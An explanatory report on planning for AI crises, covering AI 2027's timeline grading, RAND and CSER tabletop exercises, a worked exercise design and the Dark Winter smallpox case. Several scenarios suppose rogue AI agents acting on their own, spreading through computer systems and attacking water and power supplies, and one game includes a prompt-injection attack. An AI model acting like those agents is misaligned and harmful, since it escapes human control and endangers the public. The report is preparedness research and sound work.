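| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about 18 months reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which cites faster progress in AI programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, moved the estimates slightly earlier again. It also said that the estimates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption had been unclear before, so the older and newer figures are not fully comparable.

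Dates let readers check a scenario against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If something predicted for 12 months after publication took 18, events were moving at about 67% of the predicted pace. The group put the overall pace at roughly 65%. It had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

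The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, partly because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The August update raised the estimate to 70–90%, but it also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the increase is weak evidence that events were catching up with the scenario. The update also recorded a clear miss. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this.

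The grading is still unusually open for a scenario, and outsiders helped correct the model behind the dates. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal with finding real faults in it. Authors who don't plan to grade their forecasts publicly could number the months from the first event and put their calendar forecast in a separate document, which they can update without rewriting the story.

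*AI 2027* invented a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and the Centre for Future Generations invented FrontierAI. Both used real countries, since a story about rivalry between unnamed powers would be of little use to a diplomat. An invented company keeps the argument away from one firm's record, but it can also simplify the facts. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas the *AI 2027* group's own grading put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. With several companies so close, persuading one to slow down would achieve much less than it does in the story.

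Some real names are essential. *Plan A* relies on the few companies that design and make advanced chips, such as Nvidia, Huawei and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and readers could not judge the proposal without knowing who they are. A sensible rule is to invent the company that causes the disaster but name the real office that would have to respond.

### Showing uncertainty and ending with a task

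Probabilities are awkward to include in a story. AI Futures Project gives the example "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". *AI 2027* put its forecasts in a side panel, expandable boxes and supplements, and stated its uncertainty several times. Newspapers still misreported it, and the group later added a paragraph to the foreword. The two most important figures, the chance of the disaster happening by any route and the chance of events unfolding roughly as described, belong on the first page in separate sentences.

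The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations chose not to give likelihoods for their scenarios, so that officials would consider all of them instead of preparing only for the most likely one. But officials have limited budgets and will guess the odds if nobody supplies them. With five scenarios, some will assume each has a one-in-five chance. Broad likelihood bands, like those in the British risk register, would guide spending without claiming much precision.

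The four examples also differ in what readers are meant to do with them. The Government Office for Science gives policy teams the question "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my ..." This suits officials who already have a policy to test. The Centre for Future Generations opens with five lessons, such as the need for stronger cybersecurity and institutions, but they are too general to assign to anyone.

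In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo makes suggestions that are easier to act on. Engineers could build devices to check what data centres are doing. Officials could track chips, protect whistleblowers, or require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

An author can also write the instruction the reader would have to send. For example, a scenario in which a government hides chips from inspectors might end with a one-page draft letter asking the US Commerce Department to report, within 90 days, how many exported AI chips it can locate and what it would need to find the rest.

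## Running a tabletop exercise on an AI crisis

A written scenario can name the official who ought to act, but it cannot show whether that official has the legal power, information and staff to do so. A tabletop exercise comes closer because the organisers can ask the official in person. It requires a facilitator, some printed briefings and a few hours. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes such exercises as much less demanding to run than technical drills on simulated networks, and as relevant to people in less technical jobs. Most of the ministers and officials who would handle an AI crisis have such jobs.

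The RAND Corporation runs one of the largest series of tabletop exercises on AI, called Day After AGI. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the president's senior national security advisers, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. They respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then to a second turn, when the crisis has usually worsened. At the end, they review their first advice.

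### The decision and the players

Organisers should begin by writing down the decision they want to test, as a question that names who is responsible for it. An exercise can answer "Could the energy minister take a data centre offline within two hours?" A broad question such as "How should we respond to rogue AI?" will produce a good conversation and a list of recommendations that aren't addressed to anyone in particular.

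On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Participants considered five futures for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to superintelligent systems that nobody could control. The workshop's report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota), recommends that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, negotiate arms control agreements on AI, and prevent anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Canada could not carry out most of this alone. Asking such a broad question was a reasonable way to introduce officials to a wide range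 of dangers, but it did not test whether the Canadian government could handle any of them.

The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, or their advisers. They know what they have the power to do, and they take what they learn back to work, as the South Korean laboratory staff did in 2020. With substitutes, the discussion drifts towards what "the government" should do, and nobody mentions a statute, a budget or a telephone number. Of the 50 players in RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One run had 11 analysts and one official, while another had 11 officials and no analysts. RAND wanted a breadth of ideas, which is a fair reason to include both. But its report pools the results, so readers often can't tell whether a proposal came from a former deputy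 secretary or a junior analyst.

Even very senior players may be in the wrong role. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game for members and staff of two House of Representatives committees. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, the game opened with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Players then learned that Chinese hackers seemed to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attackers used AI to exploit stolen passwords, disrupt the routing of supplies and spread false information. The last complication was a prompt injection, an attack that tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions.

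The legislators had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it. In a real crisis, the president and the armed forces would make most of those decisions. Congress sets their powers and funding beforehand, so a game for legislators could usefully end with a round on what those should be. CSIS asked reporters to leave before play began so that everyone could speak freely. This probably made the discussion more honest, but the public account covers only the scenario and not what the players decided.

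Companies that own the AI systems in the exercise should take part in it. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have been preparing "day after" scenarios of their own. Their staff may bring plans that officials have never seen.

The choice of players can also determine the result. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND exercise. Players first heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding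 with Beijing. Both groups had the same briefing, so an organiser who invited only one of them would have got a clear but misleading answer. Readers could allow for this if organisers asked players to write down their views beforehand and published a summary with the findings.

### The opening situation and the injects

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control into three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, as when humanity dies out. Bounded loss of control is the most useful for an exercise with ministers, because a deviation would never reach them and strict loss of control would leave them nothing to decide.

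Each inject should force players to choose between options that all have drawbacks. An inject that doesn't affect anyone's decision only gives players information. Organisers can spot this during play because players comment on the inject and then carry on with their previous argument.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with a strong second turn, which RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to mount large-scale cyberattacks. At first, the government could at least put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, which it had funded. Then an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download,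 with few safeguards. Pressure on the developer became useless, and the players could no longer rely on their first plan.

Injects can also determine an exercise's findings in advance. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Players saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players concluded that it needed to identify attackers much faster.

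That conclusion is sensible, but the design made it almost unavoidable, because RAND withheld the attacker's identity and asked players to decide how to respond to that uncertainty. It is more informative that the responses conflicted so sharply, and that players found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. RAND says it may let players in future runs identify the attacker quickly. That would test the conclusion, because players might use the extra information badly or not need it.

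### Rules for outcomes, and Intelligence Rising

Organisers must also decide how the players' choices affect what happens next. The simplest option is to give them no effect, as RAND does by writing both turns beforehand. This keeps the runs comparable and lets one facilitator manage the room, but players may notice. If they stop defending their first decision as soon as the second briefing starts, they have probably concluded that it made no difference.

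Intelligence Rising, which its designers call a tabletop exercise, is also a wargame. It grew out of a three-person role-play that Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) joined in Oxford in 2017. That session "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. The project took shape in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained written rules in 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 trial events by early 2020, with between three and 70 participants.

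Two of the four teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can word however it likes, and decides which lines of AI research to pursue. The teams commit to their moves before seeing each other's, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results using each team's scores for diplomatic influence, military strength, cyber power and money, and sometimes a roll of the dice.

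*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams often stole one another's AI models and research secrets. Governments rarely agreed to slow down or build advanced AI jointly, and when teams did sign such an agreement, at least one of them usually broke it in secret. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but cut corners as the race neared its end. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice to delay releasing the most advanced AI, but no team ever delayed because of safety concerns. Some games went better because the players had paused development earlier.

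These patterns partly reflect how the game was designed and run. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would leave thinking it might be fast. Facilitators had to use their own judgement on questions such as whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an advanced system was, and their judgements differed. The three people who ran the games had also designed them and are co-authors of the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

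The players were unusual too. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Most were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The study's client categories include AI companies, insurers, think tanks, courses and student groups, but not governments. In the games, the facilitators found China steadier than the United States in reducing the risk of catastrophe. This is very weak evidence about China, because mostly Western players were imagining how Chinese leaders behave. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

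An organiser who lets players' choices affect outcomes can limit these problems by writing down the main rules before play, having someone who didn't design the game make the rulings, and recording the reason for each ruling. If two facilitators would rule differently on the same move, any finding that depends on that ruling reflects only one person's opinion.

### Records, debriefing and the report

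The most useful record has one line for each decision, with the time, who made it, the legal power they cited and anything they asked for but could not get. RAND's notetakers also write down capabilities that the discussion only implies. This catches needs that players don't spell out, but an analyst's idea can end up recorded as a player's request. Keeping the player's exact words in a separate column prevents that.

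A record of how often each point arose helps organisers estimate how many runs they need, since a point that rarely comes up can still be important. In just one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players realised that the rogue agents had probably compromised the communications networks that every group was relying on to organise its response. If only one group in four notices a problem of this kind, the chance that nobody notices it is 75% in a single run, about 32% across four runs and about 6% across ten.

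*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scenario that RAND ran ten times, with 119 participants in total. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Repetition makes it less likely that one forceful player produced this result, but it doesn't correct for a mistaken assumption in the scenario, which all ten groups would have shared.

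In the debriefing, the most senior person tends to speak first and the others tend to agree, which shows up as comments that all make the same point. Players should therefore spend five minutes alone writing down which decision they would change and what they lacked when they made it. They can then ask what someone could have done a year earlier to make the choice easier. RAND does this in some of its runs.

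The after-action report should go out within weeks and give each finding an owner and a date. It should also include the rules, the injects and the list of players' posts, so that outsiders can check whether the organisers rigged the result and whether the sponsor later ignored it.

### What an exercise can and cannot establish

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in authority, missing information and options that nobody has prepared. In the three European exercises, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They also had no independent way to assess the AI model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which systems those were, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible.

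These findings don't depend on the imagined crisis being likely, because someone can check them afterwards, for example by finding out whether a government has a threshold for declaring an AI emergency. Players' opinions about how well a remedy would work are much weaker evidence, since the players have usually never tried it.

An exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is or what real officials would do in one. All of RAND's runs contained a crisis because RAND wrote one, and Girven describes their purpose as preparedness, not prediction. Players have no voters to answer to, have slept the night before, and know that the emergency will end within hours. In Intelligence Rising, the worst consequence for players who release a dangerous system is losing the game.

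There is little evidence that these exercises change anyone's mind. The Intelligence Rising facilitators say they saw large changes in players' beliefs, but describe this as an impression formed during and just after the games. When they wrote, colleagues were still working on a study using surveys and interviews. Smith and colleagues report what players wanted, not whether their views had changed. The published accounts also contain little about what players did back at work, which matters most for policy. The record of Dark Winter is far fuller on that point.

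Changes in views are easy to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. The share who strongly agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. However, the event was not an exercise, and the audience was already worried, with more than half putting the risk at 40% or higher beforehand. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

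An exercise organiser could use the same kind of form, repeat it after three months and compare the players with officials still waiting to play. A single run with 12 players is too small to show much, but pooling ten runs would give a sample larger than Harvard's.

### A half-day exercise on rogue AI agents

Suppose the head of a national cyber agency wants to know whether the government could cut off AI agents that were attacking water and electricity supplies, and who would give the order. The exercise takes four hours. Players spend 20 minutes on a briefing and a private form, then 45 minutes on each of three rounds, with one 15-minute break. The debriefing takes 50 minutes and a final form takes 20.

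The exercise has 12 players. The interior minister or a deputy chairs. Six others come from the cyber agency, the intelligence service, the national AI testing institute and the energy, health and foreign ministries. The rest are the water regulator, a government lawyer, a press officer and the heads of security at the electricity grid operator and a large cloud computing company. The cloud company's seat should go to someone who really does that job, because officials will otherwise assume that the company does whatever they ask. The facilitator plays the AI developer and answers only the questions players ask, to see whether they know what to ask.

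The opening briefing is one page long and set on a Tuesday in January, a year from now. Overnight, a substation shut down and pumps stopped at two waterworks, leaving 300,000 people without water. Whoever sent the commands used genuine staff passwords. Each round then begins with an inject, a new development in the scenario, and the players have 30 minutes to decide how to respond.

| Time in the story | Inject | Decision it forces | Measure of success |
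|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 7 a.m. | A third waterworks fails. The intelligence service suspects a foreign government but has little evidence. | Is this a national emergency, and who is in charge? | The chair names one lead official and the law that gives that person authority |
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | The cloud company traces the commands to AI agents in one of its data centres, which also holds the records of 40 hospitals. | Should the government take the data centre offline? | Someone with the power to decide signs a written order or refusal, and the hospitals have a way to keep working |
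| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Copies of the agents appear on servers in the country that the intelligence service suspected. | Should the government ask that country for help? | Players name a person to call and list the technical data they can share |

The third inject presents the dilemma from Robot Insurgency without naming it. A group that publicly accused the foreign government on Tuesday will find it much harder to ask for help on Wednesday. The notetaker should therefore mark which first-round actions would have made sense whoever was responsible, such as telling water companies to run their pumps by hand.

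A round counts as a success only if the players meet the measure in time and the legal authority and equipment they relied on exist. A lawyer and an engineer who did not play check the authority and equipment during the following week. For example, the minister might sign an order to the cloud company after 20 minutes, but the lawyer might then find that emergency law covers water and electricity companies and not cloud providers. The round would fail, but it would have revealed the kind of gap the exercise is meant to find.

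The exercise is worthwhile even if the government fails all three rounds, as long as the organisers can say afterwards which power, fact or piece of equipment was missing.

### From findings to capabilities

A morning's exercise might produce 20 findings, and no government will pay to fix them all. A government also shouldn't plan around a single imagined crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose which findings to fix. They define a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing an AI system in use, and rate each capability against every scenario in a varied collection.

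Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then score, from one to three, how much the capability would improve the outcome and how much its use would harm others.

The government can then choose a rule that suits its priorities. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed and scores at least two for effect and no more than two for harm. A "decisive-only" rule requires a three for effect. The invented ratings below compare two capabilities that the worked exercise might show to be missing.

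| Scenario | Taking a data centre offline | Assembling officials and companies within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents in one data centre | Effect 3, harm 2 | Effect 2, harm 1 |
| Rogue agents in many countries | Effect 1, harm 3 | Effect 2, harm 1 |
| Criminals using a downloaded AI model | Effect 1, harm 2 | Effect 2, harm 1 |
| A virus designed with AI | Not needed | Effect 2, harm 1 |
| **Passes the no-regret rule** | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
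| **Passes the decisive-only rule** | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Assembling people quickly helps a little in all four crises but resolves none of them. Taking a data centre offline could end one of the crises but is useless in the other three.

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar split in their pilot. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government missing only one of those 12 might still fail.

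The pilot is too small to guide spending. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The method also does not cover what a capability would cost or when to build it. Giving every scenario equal weight lets whoever picks the scenarios decide the priorities. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. An agency that rehearsed only scenarios about rogue AI agents would end up with a similarly skewed list.

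It may also be unclear who should do the rating. Britain already assesses 23 national response capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues think the rating would fit naturally into that process, but they found no body responsible for deciding what an AI crisis would require across departments.

The cyber agency in the example can easily agree who joins the first call and test the telephone numbers. Gaining the power to disconnect a cloud provider is harder because it requires a change in the law and a plan for the hospitals. Once both are in place, the agency can rerun the second round with different players to see whether the order works.

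## Timing, and what Dark Winter did to smallpox policy

An exercise can reveal a real gap and still change nothing, because the officials who could close it have more urgent work. A disaster can change those priorities in a day. This happened in 2001 with Dark Winter, an American exercise about a smallpox attack. Few officials paid it much attention that summer, but after the attacks of 11 September, one of its designers was briefing members of Congress and the administration almost constantly.

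### Thirteen days in an imagined December

Four organisations staged Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, John Hamre of the think tank CSIS had the idea. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University designed the exercise with Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research organisation. A terrorism institute in Oklahoma City paid for it. O'Toole's *Smallpox* (1999) had already set out an attack scenario, which opens with the vice-president visiting a city of 2.5 million people.

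In Dark Winter, twelve people played the members of the National Security Council, a visiting governor and his press secretary. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the directors of the CIA and the FBI, posts they had once held, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Five journalists played the press, and about 60 observers watched.

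The final script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) covers three meetings set in December 2002. Terrorists have released smallpox in shopping malls in three states. About 3,000 people will fall ill in the first wave, but at the first meeting the players hear of only 20 confirmed cases.

| Meeting | Cases | States affected | Deaths | Vaccine doses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
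| 9 December | 20 | 1, with suspected cases in 2 more | None reported | 12 million |
| 15 December | 2,000 | 15 | 300 | 1.25 million |
| 22 December | 16,000 | 25 | 1,000 | None |

The first decision is how to ration 12 million doses in a country of 280 million. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and essential workers would leave 8.9 million doses, while vaccinating three whole cities and sending a supply to every state would leave 1.4 million. By the second meeting, officials have given way to political pressure and sent doses to 15 states. Crowds are rioting at vaccination sites, 20 hospitals in Oklahoma have closed, and Texas has shut its border with Oklahoma. At the last meeting, O'Toole, playing a senior health official, projects three million cases and a million deaths by early February.

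### Before and after 11 September

Nunn told a House hearing on 23 July that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". The hearing did not speed up the vaccine supply. The government kept to the 2004 delivery date in the contract it had signed in 2000 for 40 million new doses. According to Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that O'Toole later joined, few people heard about the exercise at first, and those who did were not very alarmed by a simulation.

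The government's vaccine advisers were not alarmed either. In the month of the exercise, they published updated advice that the risk of exposure to smallpox was too low to justify vaccinating health workers in advance. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, quotes their reasoning. The advisers left open the possibility of changing their position if a deliberate release became more likely.

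After 11 September, Lewis Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, showed Cheney a video of Dark Winter, and Cheney then pressed for a briefing of the real National Security Council, according to an extract from Jane Mayer's *The Dark Side* on AbeBooks. Larsen also briefed Cheney. In NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, a news report from that autumn, Larsen describes carrying a vial of harmless powder, chemically close to weaponised anthrax, into the White House and other offices without any security officer asking him about it.

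Pitt Med, relying largely on the designers, reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of Cheney's briefing. In NNBW's more modest account, the Bush administration moved delivery of the 40 million doses up from 2004 to 2002. Those doses and the existing stock together would have covered fewer than one in five Americans.

The larger order came after the anthrax attacks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* recounts that a letter containing anthrax reached a media company in Florida about three weeks after 11 September, and that more letters went to news organisations and politicians. The health department then set out to have enough smallpox vaccine for every American by the end of 2002, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning*. Pitt Med later put the stock at 300 million doses.

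### A vaccination programme that few people joined

After buying vaccine, the government still had to decide who should receive it before an attack. The existing vaccine causes serious and occasionally fatal complications, a risk that is hard to justify for a disease that no longer exists in nature. In June 2002 the chairman of the government's advisers suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people who would investigate the first cases and treat the first patients. Cheney reportedly wanted to vaccinate widely because he doubted that the health department could do it fast enough after an outbreak began.

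The advisers raised their figure to 500,000 in October. They had realised that smallpox patients would go to the nearest emergency room instead of a designated hospital, so they multiplied roughly 5,100 hospitals by 100 staff each. Their chairman called this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. White House officials had reportedly suggested the same number earlier, and some observers suspected pressure.

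President George W. Bush announced the programme on 13 December 2002. It would offer the vaccine first to 500,000 health workers, then to as many as 10 million emergency workers, and finally to members of the public who insisted. By the end of 2004 fewer than 40,000 people had received the vaccine, less than 8% of the first target.

The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* attributes the failure mainly to a lack of explanation. The president said several times that he had no information that an attack was imminent. Officials never told health workers why smallpox was the priority, why they should accept the vaccine before an attack, or where the figure of 10 million came from. The review concludes that senior officials in the executive branch had presumably prevented the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency,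 from speaking freely. The programme also never paused to check its assumptions, although people working on it had asked for a pause.

Hospitals worried about compensation and legal liability too, and many health workers suspected that the programme had more to do with the approaching war in Iraq than with medicine. The programme also displaced other work for those who took part. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local health agencies said that their smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism.

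### Ten new cases from every patient

The projection of three million cases depended on the assumption that each patient would infect ten others, who would each infect ten more. The exercise's designers considered this conservative. According to the script, each case had historically caused 13 to 20 new infections, about 80% of Americans had no effective immunity, and people travelled more than in the past. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre, pointed to real outbreaks, such as one in Yugoslavia in 1972 in which a single patient infected 38 people.

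Epidemiologists objected that such outbreaks were exceptional. Michael Lane, a former head of the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people. Patients become infectious only once they have symptoms, when most feel too ill to leave their beds. Lane called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) adds that the exercise drew largely on the Yugoslav epidemic, which mainly struck marginalised Albanian communities in Kosovo with little access to public health services. The transmission rate in those communities was a poor guide to how smallpox would spread in Oklahoma City.

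The critics' lower figures also have a weakness. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* summarises an analysis that put the usual rate at four to six new infections per patient. According to the analysis, estimates of around two had overlooked the immunity already present in the populations studied. It also found rates of 10 to 12 in hospitals and in poor, crowded districts. Dark Winter's figure was therefore defensible for the first days of an outbreak, before doctors recognised the disease, but much harder to defend for later rounds of infection, when the whole country would have been watching for the rash.

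Small differences in the rate have very large effects. The table starts with the script's 3,000 cases and covers three more rounds of infection. The last column uses the script's figure of 100 contacts per patient.

| New cases per patient | Cases in the last round | Contacts to vaccinate over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000,000 | 333 million |
| 5 | 375,000 | 47 million |
| 3 | 81,000 | 12 million |
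| 2 | 24,000 | 4.5 million |

The real numbers of contacts would be lower, because many patients would share contacts and vaccination would slow the spread. But the comparison shows how much the assumed transmission rate determined the conclusion. If each patient infects ten others, the contacts outnumber the American population, and only vaccine for everyone seems adequate. The 12 million doses the country already had might just have been enough if each patient infects three. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed a rate of three and 100 initial cases. In its model, quarantine alone could end the outbreak if authorities isolated at least half of the people with symptoms each day.

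The case for a larger stockpile holds across most of this range, since 12 million doses fall far short at a rate of five. Vaccinating millions of people before any attack is much harder to justify, because that also depends on how likely an attack is, and the exercise assumed one.

### How the number travelled

The slide notes in the script call the projection "highly speculative". That warning was easy to omit once people outside the exercise began citing the result. Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to Dark Winter several times, and that the vaccination plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. Supporters of action against Iraq also used the exercise. A Belfer Center opinion article cited it while warning that Saddam Hussein's weapons meant the greatest danger was only months away.

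None of this proves that the transmission rate of ten determined the size of the programme. The advisers based their figure of 500,000 on a count of hospitals, and the Institute of Medicine found little information about how the White House reached its decisions. Cheney reportedly wanted to vaccinate early because he thought the government would distribute vaccine too slowly. The exercise may have encouraged that belief more through its scenes of riots and failing hospitals, which the designers also wrote, than through its arithmetic.

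A model with a much lower transmission rate than Dark Winter's was in print a year before Bush announced the vaccination programme. Steven Milloy, a partisan critic, had used the model to attack Dark Winter's assumption in a Fox News column before the study was published, but he still supported the faster vaccine order. Officials could likewise have kept the stockpile while reconsidering the plan to vaccinate 10 million people.

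Dark Winter's designers later chose a lower transmission rate, of one to three, for Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise in which former world leaders faced a smallpox attack. Bradley Smith, one of the organisers, gave the reason in Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*: "Frankly, it's a big enough problem as it is". Even at that rate, nearly 90,000 people died in the scenario, and the players found that their countries had no agreed way of sharing vaccine.

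### What the attacks would have produced alone

The evidence that Dark Winter affected policy is stronger than the evidence for *The Day After* under the same tests, at least for the vaccine supply. Cheney saw the video before the government sped up the contract, and a news report from the time describes his briefing. The chain from the exercise to his chief of staff, to him and then to the National Security Council is also short.

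There are strong rival explanations, however. The contract for 40 million doses predated the exercise by a year, and after 11 September any health secretary might have asked the manufacturer to hurry. *Smallpox Research Activities* (LeDuc, Damon and colleagues, 2002) describes a joint federal programme of smallpox research that had been running for two years. American intelligence had picked up the first hints of a Soviet smallpox weapons programme in 1989, and although many officials disbelieved them at first, former Soviet scientists later supplied extensive details. Cheney also had a personal reason to fear biological attack. ABC News' *Cheney Thought He Had Lethal Anthrax Dose* (2008) reports Mayer's account that Cheney believed he had received a fatal dose of anthrax that autumn. This came a few weeks after the briefing, so it may explain why he stayed interested but not why he asked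 in the first place.

The attacks alone would almost certainly have brought more money for biodefence, but it is less clear that they would have made smallpox the priority. The hijackers used aircraft, and the letters contained anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. NNBW's report on the faster vaccine delivery does not mention the anthrax letters, so the decision probably came before the letters became public. Dark Winter is a good explanation for why senior officials were thinking about smallpox in those weeks. It probably brought the vaccine forward by some months and strengthened the argument for a national supply, which has outlasted the administration that bought it.

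Dark Winter's influence on the vaccination programme is much less certain. The government announced the programme fifteen months after the briefing, when it was preparing for war with a country it suspected of holding the virus. Rose (2006), in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*, points to persistent advocacy and a growing consensus among health and security specialists. That consensus did not extend to vaccinating the public. Henderson, whose centre had helped design the exercise, opposed public vaccination on safety grounds.

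### A film that opened twelve days early

*The China Syndrome*, the thriller that gave ABC the idea for *The Day After*, had even better timing. It opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979, and on 28 March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In the film, operators believe the reactor has too much water because of a faulty gauge, and they nearly uncover its core. The operators in Pennsylvania misread their instruments in much the same way.

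The film gave audiences a picture of a meltdown just before the accident at Three Mile Island, but it contained no proposal that officials could adopt. Its villains fake safety records for the plant's welds, which was not the problem at Three Mile Island. President Carter appointed a commission to study the accident, and it recommended better training for operators, clearer control rooms and a reorganised regulator. It would very probably have made the same recommendations without the film.

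An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had proposed part of the remedy a year earlier. In February 1978, after a similar incident at another plant, he urged the company to tell operators not to cut off emergency cooling too soon. The company had not passed on this advice when the accident happened.

### Having the remedy ready

The smallpox vaccine order moved quickly because a contract, a manufacturer and a delivery date already existed. The vaccination programme had no such preparation. It needed hospitals' consent, a way to compensate people harmed by the vaccine, and an explanation health workers would accept. A policy window may stay open for only weeks, so the organisers of an AI scenario should do this kind of preparation before it opens.

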